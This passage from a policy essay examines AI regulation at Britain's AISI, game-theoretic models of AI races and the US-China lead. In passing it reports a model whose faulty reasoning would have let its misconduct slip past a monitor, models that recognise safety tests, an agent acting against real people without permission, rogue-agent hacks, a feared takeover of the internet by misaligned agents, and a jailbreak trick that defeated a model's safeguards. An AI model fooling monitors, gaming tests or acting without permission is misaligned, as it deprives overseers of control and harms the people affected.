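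A country can also put technical expertise and enforcement in separate bodies. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, propose a flexible British regulator for the most advanced AI development, working from broad principles. AISI could advise this regulator, which would issue the orders and penalties. That might protect AISI's working relationship with developers, or developers might share less once they knew the findings would go to a regulator. Britain set up both AISI and the taskforce it grew out of in 2023, but creating legal powers takes longer. Ministers proposed a regulator for online harms in April 2019, then decided to give the job to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator, and Parliament did not pass the law until October 2023.

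Officials can also use AI themselves. Two British pilots have helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI used both automated tools and human experts to search its July transcripts, which a small staff could hardly do by hand at scale. Such tools take weeks or months to adopt and mainly require computing power and time to check their output. Xavier (2026) adds in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that agencies benefit only if they also change their routines and settle who is responsible for a decision.

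The checking matters because a tool that reads a model's reasoning may accept it even when it is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident inside Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Officials who can't assess a model themselves would also struggle to assess the model they use to check it.

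These methods barely reduce the country's lead over a rival, because a government can recruit experts and test models while developers continue training. Developers lose only the few researchers the government hires from them.

### Expertise and independence

AISI tells applicants that their colleagues will include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few other places teach people to build frontier models, so AISI can hardly avoid hiring from them. An official who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it, and one who has just left a developer may share its assumptions without noticing. AISI defends the use of open internet access and disabled filters in July as common practice in frontier AI evaluations. Nothing suggests that its staff's backgrounds led to the error, but when government and industry testers have learned the same habits, fewer people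 are left to question those habits.

The usual remedies for conflicts of interest are bans on holding shares in the companies, rules that keep officials out of decisions about former employers, and a waiting period before officials can join a company they oversaw, but each makes the job less attractive. A two-year ban on working for any developer would be a far greater burden on a departing AI researcher than on most officials, and some researchers would turn down the post because of it. A government might do better to apply the strictest rules to the few people who make regulatory decisions and milder ones to those who run tests.

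AISI has lost senior people recently. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director. Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. These changes leave less experience at the top of an institute built around a few specialists. They are not evidence of capture, particularly as Leung remains AISI's vice-chair.

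Dependence on developers for access may be the greater threat to an institute's independence. An institute that embarrasses a developer could find it harder to get access to the next model. AISI published unflattering findings about Mythos 5 and Anthropic cooperated throughout, which is encouraging, but AISI had already made the case public, and obstructing the investigation would have made a developer look bad. A legal right to test models, like the EU's, means that access doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. It does less to secure the informal help that investigators also need, such as an engineer's explanation of how a model came to behave as it did.

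Government experts can also come to depend on AI companies for resources. The British government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to police developers, but a minister would naturally consult its scientists, among others, about whether those companies' models make such threats worse.

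Legislators also depend on the experts. The Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it needed to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work, but its request went unconfirmed for almost two months.

### Is ignorance a reason not to regulate?

Officials can enforce some AI rules without understanding AI, so their lack of expertise is not enough reason to oppose all regulation, although people often argue that it is. Suppose a law required developers to keep the full reasoning of their agents and hand it to AISI after a serious incident. AISI's investigators would need to be experts, but the official enforcing the law would only need to check that the records had arrived and were complete.

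The argument is much stronger against rules that prescribe technical methods. If Parliament had made the best current practice for hacking tests compulsory in early 2026, the law might well have required open internet access and disabled filters, which would have forced other testers to repeat AISI's mistake. A law that approved any model with a clean record in simulated tests would reward developers whose models recognise the tests. Officials with little expertise would also be slow to notice that either law had failed.

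If officials don't intervene, the developer makes the decision. The developer knows more than they do but may not know enough, and it makes money from the release. Neither Anthropic nor AISI can yet say with confidence why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

Britain has spent a decade trying a more moderate approach, which is to learn first and legislate later. In 2016 a Commons committee judged that further study should come before regulation, and Ritchie and colleagues trace the same wait-and-see approach through the following years. The government elected in 2024 promised rules for frontier AI but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, and MPs were still debating the voluntary approach in May 2026. Britain gained an excellent testing institute in those years but not the law that the study was supposed to prepare, which suggests that lack of knowledge was not the only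 obstacle.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may be badly aimed, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. Starting from this dilemma, Xavier recommends that public institutions decide in advance which capabilities or patterns of incidents will automatically trigger independent review, tighter access or suspension, and that they revise these arrangements every three or six months. He has not tested the scheme, and someone would still have to measure a capability to know whether it had met the trigger. Triggers based on incidents would require less of regulators. After July, an official would only have needed to establish that an AI agent had acted against real people without permission, which AISI did within hours by reading the record of the run.

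## How does competition change the pace and the risk?

When a developer finds a danger in its own AI system, its decision whether to slow down depends partly on what its rivals will do. Economists and philosophers have studied this choice with mathematical models, which are too simple to forecast dates or probabilities but help identify the conditions under which a race becomes reckless.

### Why more rivals can mean less safety

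*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* is the loser's enmity towards the winner. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

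Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If skill varies over a range of *µ*, a team that trims its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *d* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. The cost is that its AI is slightly more dangerous if it wins. Among *n* equal teams this happens one time in *n*, so the cost is *d*/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which gives

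*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

up to the maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster would be 25%. Five teams would choose 0.3, for a 70% chance. An extra rival doesn't change how much a small edge helps, but it makes each team less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

Better information generally makes the two-team race more dangerous. If each team knows its own skill, the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 50%, because a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to compensate. If the teams also know each other's skill, the chance rises to 52%, because a leader with a rival close behind skimps on safety too. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, making every team's skill public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. And when teams know only their own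 skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the result about information to the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. If luck matters too, companies or states that discover they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, because doing so would hardly change who wins. This reduction in risk often outweighs the extra risk from those that discover they are level. A law that makes developers publish their capabilities could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the developers are and how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

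Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. Risk rises as more of the danger comes from the losers, partly because weaker teams cut more corners and partly because each team relies on the others to be cautious.

### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead follows three companies through takeoff, the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly all mental work. When the companies race, each devotes 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research.

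Total computing power doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles its speed. Better models also speed up research, tenfold by the end of the takeoff period. Most of the progress therefore comes late, and in an 18-month takeoff the companies need about 15 months to get halfway.

The danger at any moment comes from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Both dangers grow with capability and shrink with safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

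If the companies slow down, they reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spend longer there. At racing speed, the added knowledge lowers the risk about four times as much as the longer exposure raises it. If all three companies took one more month, the chance of getting through without a catastrophe would rise from 25% to about 27%, a relative gain of a little over 8%. The industry would lose only 0.25% of its value by receiving its profits a month later, so a rule that bound all three would slow them down.

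A company deciding alone has no reason to slow down. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them, so if one takes an extra month while the other two keep racing, everyone's chance of survival rises by only about 2.75%. Each rival gets the same extra safety, but only the slower company loses anything by the delay. It loses 0.25% by waiting and about 2.5% by falling behind in the contest for commercial leadership, which is worth half the industry's final value. These losses total about 2.75%, which cancels the company's gain from the added safety.

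Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the two sides balance when companies devote half their computing power to research. At this strength, a company a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize.

### Why half the research does not take twice as long

Gan derives a formula for the length of the takeoff period. With the baseline numbers, it becomes

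2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1),

where *T* is the length in months and *x* is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research. Suppose *x* falls from 50 to 25. The square root is then 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side comes to 3.586. Two raised to the power of 1.842 is 3.586, and 1.842 × 12 gives 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore adds only about four months.

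Diminishing returns explain part of this. If computing power stayed constant, halving the research share would lengthen 18 months to about 25.5 months, rather than 36. Growth in computing power lowers the figure to 22.1 months, because a slower company does its later research with more chips.

To stretch the takeoff period to 69 months, the companies would therefore have to cut research to 0.06% of their computing power. By the end of that period they would have almost 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start, so even 0.06% would be more than three times the amount they first used for research. Capping the research share would gain a government little time unless the cap were very low or the government also limited the growth in total computing power.

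### What the race costs

Gan compares the race with a common rule, which sets one research share for every company to maximise their joint value.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
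| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Companies race because they compete for a prize and because they ignore the danger they cause to one another, and each incentive makes the other stronger. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 12% if the companies no longer competed for the prize but still ignored that danger, and to 33% if they took full account of the danger but still competed for the prize.

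Requiring companies to put more into safety helps less than one might expect. If every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research, the racing companies would raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75.0% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance would be 4.1%. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no speed limit, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

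This example also shows a weakness in the model. A company that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for research has none left for its customers. Gan's companies can do this because the model counts only their value at the end of the takeoff period, not the revenue they earn on the way. Real developers need customers to pay for the next AI model, so they probably could not race this hard.

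Gan also finds that if each company published all its capability findings immediately, companies would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would speed up its competitors too. But the model does not include foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The number of companies comes from the same example, as does the judgement that strict regulation would cut the risk to about 40%, which Gan used to set how much the companies learn about safety each year. The growth of computing power, the returns to research and the size of the prize are Gan's own assumptions. The 69 months follows from all these assumptions, so it is not a forecast of what a law would achieve.

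A common rule still reduces the risk under a lower estimate of the danger, but by less. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of the 69 under the higher estimate.

The model breaks down when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest would make companies settle on a research share of 50%. The same total danger falls into fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous model is worse and companies have more reason to hurry through. If the contest stays as strong as in the baseline, they race at the maximum research share of 95%. The breakdown below 13 months seriously limits the model, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period run from 9 to 18 months.

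The 50% share also cannot be an equilibrium if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although these estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

The conclusion depends most on whether more time makes AI safer. If safety research produced no knowledge, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

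### When companies can respond to each other

The companies in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment, and find that the companies can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing company's capability. Disaster is possible only while the leading company's capability is above the threshold. Pacing in this model means keeping capability level with the threshold.

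Suppose a company's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it races and shrinks at a rate of 1 when its rival races, and the threshold rises half as fast as a racing company. If both companies pace, each gives up 1 in growth but avoids 0.5 in losses to its rival, for a net cost of 0.5. If only one paces, it bears the whole cost of 1. When the rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, the companies race. Above 1, a company does better by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, so racing cannot continue indefinitely. Between 0.5 and 1, both may race or both may pace, and each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

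Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a disaster rate of 0.9. If a leader slows until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival joins it in pacing instead, slowing down was the right choice, even though the danger is the same.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In this example, a company that can hide its progress for six months can build a three-month lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if rivals can detect a speed-up quickly. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about internal models, while Armstrong and colleagues warn that information can make a race worse. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how skilled they or their rivals are before making a single choice of safety level, and those that turn out to be weak or closely matched choose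 less safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether a rival has sped up and can punish it by speeding up too.

Both companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know where the safety threshold is, but no real developer does. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. Disagreement about the danger could similarly stop developers from cooperating.

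The number of companies matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. A company whose rivals are racing would suffer any catastrophe they caused anyway, so it may as well try to win. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, suggests that this explains why AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it.

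In this model, the effect of restricting computing power depends on the number of companies. More resources per company always bring powerful AI sooner, but with few companies they can also make it safer, because each company puts some of the extra into safety work. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each. Critics of pacing fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies, and none of these models includes the harm that a few dominant companies could do to customers.

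### What happens when one company slows down?

In Gan's model of three companies, one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule does. If one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. But if the prize for winning is small compared with what a company keeps without winning, a modest slowdown by one company makes the others speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic and expect rivals to slow down too, provided the first company's commitment is credible.

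Amodei expects a good example to spread through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The commentator thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a developer racing to the front to set an example also encourages others to race. Hiring may spread practices that recruits like and that require little sacrifice, but it is less clear that a rival would give up part of its lead to attract recruits.

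Developers voluntarily slowed down several times in 2026. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed temporary pauses in some advanced training because of concern about rogue AI agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said it would wait longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

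OpenAI's decision is weak evidence that companies will give up their lead, because a company can shelve a release and keep training the next model. A company also has selfish reasons to hold back a model that goes beyond its instructions, because customers may sue or leave. The race models mostly omit these costs, so they underestimate how often a company will slow down out of self-interest.

Anthropic is delaying its next model by six weeks, which Amodei calls substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now represents about as much progress on those tasks as twelve weeks did then. But in Gan's model, arriving six weeks late would reduce a company's chance of winning the prize only from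 33% to 31%. Investors did not seem worried either, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when to resume. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month, and it kept releasing products throughout the autumn. The blogger still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a delay they cannot see, even if it makes Anthropic's own work safer.

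Some promises of restraint depend on what competitors do. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to resume racing can help restrain a rival, so this provision may be more than an escape clause. The threat deters only a rival that would gain from mutual restraint and can show that it is complying. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

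### From companies to states

Gan's figure of 69 months is based on a rule that binds every company in the race, but an American law would not cover Chinese developers. If they kept racing, part of the danger would remain, and the American companies would lose some of their lead.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The same reasoning could hold if both governments fear the same disaster and can see what the other is doing. Hidden progress would be a greater obstacle if a government kept its best systems in secret military laboratories. Hostility also affects the risk: in the earlier race between two ignorant teams, halving their enmity leads both to choose complete safety, which removes the danger. Two governments that each see the other's success as a catastrophe would be closer to the original case, with its 25% chance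 of disaster.

States also have options that companies lack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage. In the model, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in a single round each side does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible when Root adds risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

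Copying is another difference, at least in degree. A trailing country advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, so its progress slows as it catches up and has less left to copy. Gan (2026) concludes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a leader that pauses would stay ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests.

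## Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival state?

American officials who oppose a slowdown usually cite China. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Whether the United States would lose its lead by pausing depends on how far ahead its developers are and how much of China's progress comes from copying them. Researchers have rough estimates of both.

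### The case for racing

The argument against slowing down starts from the idea that the country with the best AI will set the terms for everyone else. According to the White House's AI Action Plan, quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the country with the largest AI sector will write the world's AI standards and gain wealth and military strength from the technology. In September 2026, Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

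Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access to it in April 2026. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had the same tool for defence. Strong models also speed up research on chips, weapons and the next AI model, so a small lead can grow. On this view, a month's delay now could matter much more than the same delay later.

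Republican Senator Ted Cruz argues that the United States must beat China by innovating faster, and must not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accepts that speed has dangers, but thinks the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, shares the fear of losing the lead, and has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

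AI companies have encouraged this fear, and it serves their interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the tactic to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. But the argument could still be correct, even if companies make it for selfish reasons.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) tests the argument against slowing down by the standard of national security. He finds that it assumes three things: moving faster produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and a country is safer arriving first with few safeguards than later with more. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, but the evidence against some is stronger than against others.

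### How far ahead is the United States?

The most useful estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models measure it in time. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can estimate how long ago an American model first matched today's best Chinese model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that this gap has averaged about seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that a recent Epoch comparison between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found a gap of six to seven months.

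Epoch measures the lead by public release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's writer adds two months to the American lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the lead at four to eight months. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said it was six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*).

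Percentages give a different impression of the gap between American and Chinese models, and they depend heavily on the choice of test. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, because a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4 (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). In November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines other tests, and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28%. When two models both get most of the answers right on a test, neither can be far ahead. Rankings also change sharply with each release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

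Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead is that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Many people thought China had caught up when DeepSeek made its breakthrough in January 2025, but almost two years later the best Chinese models were still about six months behind. So the United States has kept its lead, though it has each new capability to itself for only about six months.

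### Why China's pace depends on America's

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares Chinese AI to a water skier pulled by an American speedboat. He suggests that if American AI slows down, Chinese AI will too (Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026)).

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is the best-documented way that followers benefit from the leader's progress. To collect enough answers, a follower sends the leading model huge numbers of questions and tasks, often through accounts that hide who is asking. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of doing this through millions of requests since at least late 2024, possibly with their government's knowledge. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their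 progress. Followers can also adopt methods that the leader has shown to work, buy training materials a few months later for much less, and steal secrets or whole models.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power that the top American developers have over Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months, to about the gap that Epoch observes. The estimate for distillation rests on little evidence, mainly experiments such as those DeepSeek ran when it distilled its own R1 model.

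These figures suggest how long an American halt could last before China caught up. During a halt, Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models but would get no new ones. Catching up should therefore take them longer than the present gap of about seven months, but less than the 13 or 14 months by which ChinaTalk thinks China would trail if it could not follow the Americans at all. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year.

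Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to stop distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and using automatic filters to spot suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers get 90% to 99% less data as a result. ChinaTalk expects the defences to work less well for programming, because customers have to see the code a model writes and a follower can run that code to check whether it works. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

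Better defences would strengthen one argument for slowing down and weaken another. They should widen the American lead, which would give the United States more time for a slowdown. But if Chinese developers can no longer copy American models, an American slowdown will no longer slow them, and each month of delay will shorten the lead by a full month.

### What safety rules cost

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in 2025 how far the safety rules then under discussion would set America back in the AI race. His Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, considers bills in California and New York and a proposal for a federal law. These would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and warn the government if they could.

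Alexander estimated the budgets of two non-profits that run such tests at $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a developer to do the same. He expected the next generation of models to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost. People who work at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in total. He added another 1% for what campaigners might demand next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

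At the time, Alexander credited the United States with ten times China's computing power and thought this was worth a lead of one to two years. If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys an advantage of about 9.8 times instead of ten. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so the length of the lead depends on the logarithm of the advantage. The share of the lead that the rules would use up is

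1 − log(9.8) / log(10) ≈ 0.9%,

which comes to three to six days.

He also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten, with ten such rules instead of one or two. Training would then cost twice as much, the advantage would fall from tenfold to fivefold, and the lead would shrink by 30%, or about four to seven months. That would matter, but none of the bills he examined proposed anything like it.

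His estimate leaves out every measure meant to slow development, including a pause by the United States alone. He points out that most campaigners for a pause want China to join it. The AI Futures Project proposes stronger domestic rules, one of which would let companies use only 5% of their computing power to improve capabilities. If they now use half, as in Gan's model of the race, the rule would cut that use tenfold. On IFP's figures, the American advantage in computing power for research would fall from 16 times to 1.6, and a 13-month lead would eventually shrink to about two months, even before China copied anything. The AI Futures Project therefore treats such rules as temporary and expects the United States to speed up again if China comes close.

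Abiri argues that good regulation can make companies faster. His examples include American drug approval, where the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms gave the regulator more resources and firm deadlines. British financial companies that tested products in a regulatory sandbox also got to market sooner than those going through ordinary authorisation. But both examples compare faster regulation with slower regulation, so neither shows that AI developers would move faster with a regulator than without one. A 9.9-month review would also take longer than the gap that Epoch measures.

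The racing argument is therefore weak against disclosure and testing requirements, which delay developers by only days, and much stronger against long approval processes and deep cuts in research.

### What China already requires

Chinese developers also work under binding rules. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to file its algorithm with the authorities, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values". Abiri reports that the assessment delayed ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, by roughly six months. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

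The Chinese government worries about the race too. Before the rules took effect, regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, along with an output-accuracy clause that companies could not realistically have met. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

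The rules do little about catastrophic risk. They mainly control what a chatbot may tell the public, and they apply only to public services, so they do not cover a dangerous model that a developer uses in-house. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it also cites a test by CAISI, the American government's testing centre. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

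An American law requiring developers to test AI models for biological weapons risks would impose a duty that Chinese developers may not share, but it would reduce the American lead very little. Xi Jinping called for strong AI regulation and oversight at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, though such statements do not show that China would slow down if the United States did.

### Does arriving first make a country safer?

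A lead of a few months helps defenders. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers who get a similar model half a year later will find fewer bugs to exploit. Abiri underrates this benefit when he treats a short lead as hardly worth having.

But faster American progress also means China gets the same capabilities sooner. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies' security is far too weak to keep out a determined state, so a race to superhuman AI could end with China stealing the winning model almost at once. A company that slowed down and used the time to improve its security might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

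Being ahead does not protect against a developer's own accidents. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. An American company could cause this without any Chinese involvement, and the leading company would probably be the first capable of it.

The case for racing is strongest if AI soon begins to improve itself very quickly. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this takeoff period run from 9 to 18 months, so a country seven months ahead could be well on its way to superhuman AI before its rival started. A short lead might then be decisive, but developers would also have the least time to notice and correct a dangerous flaw. Both risks are smaller if takeoff is slow, so expecting a fast takeoff is a reason for caution as well as for speed.

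### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei has long argued that the United States can have both safety and a lead if it first widens the lead. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that export controls could create a margin over China. He suggested that developers with a two-year lead might spend six months of it making sure their systems were safe.

Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could lead China by 12 to 24 months by 2028, much longer than today's lead, if they curb both distillation and the evasion of export controls. Chinese developers get banned chips through smugglers, and prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese developers also rent the same chips in foreign data centres, which was legal when Anthropic wrote in May because the controls covered sales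 but not remote use.

Export controls affect the lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander, using IFP's projections, wrote that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. By the same logarithmic reasoning as before, reducing that ratio from ten to two would eventually erase 70% of the lead, or 8 to 17 months. The safety rules he examined would shorten the lead by less than a week. He found that some of the loudest opponents of those rules, including Sacks, supported chip sales.

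Abiri doubts that controls work for long, because scarcity pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk replies that developers with more chips can run more experiments, and so should find more of these improvements. Recent events support the case for controls. After the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, Zhipu reportedly postponed releases, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. But China can retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American missiles and drones need, and American data centres depend on Chinese components (NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*).

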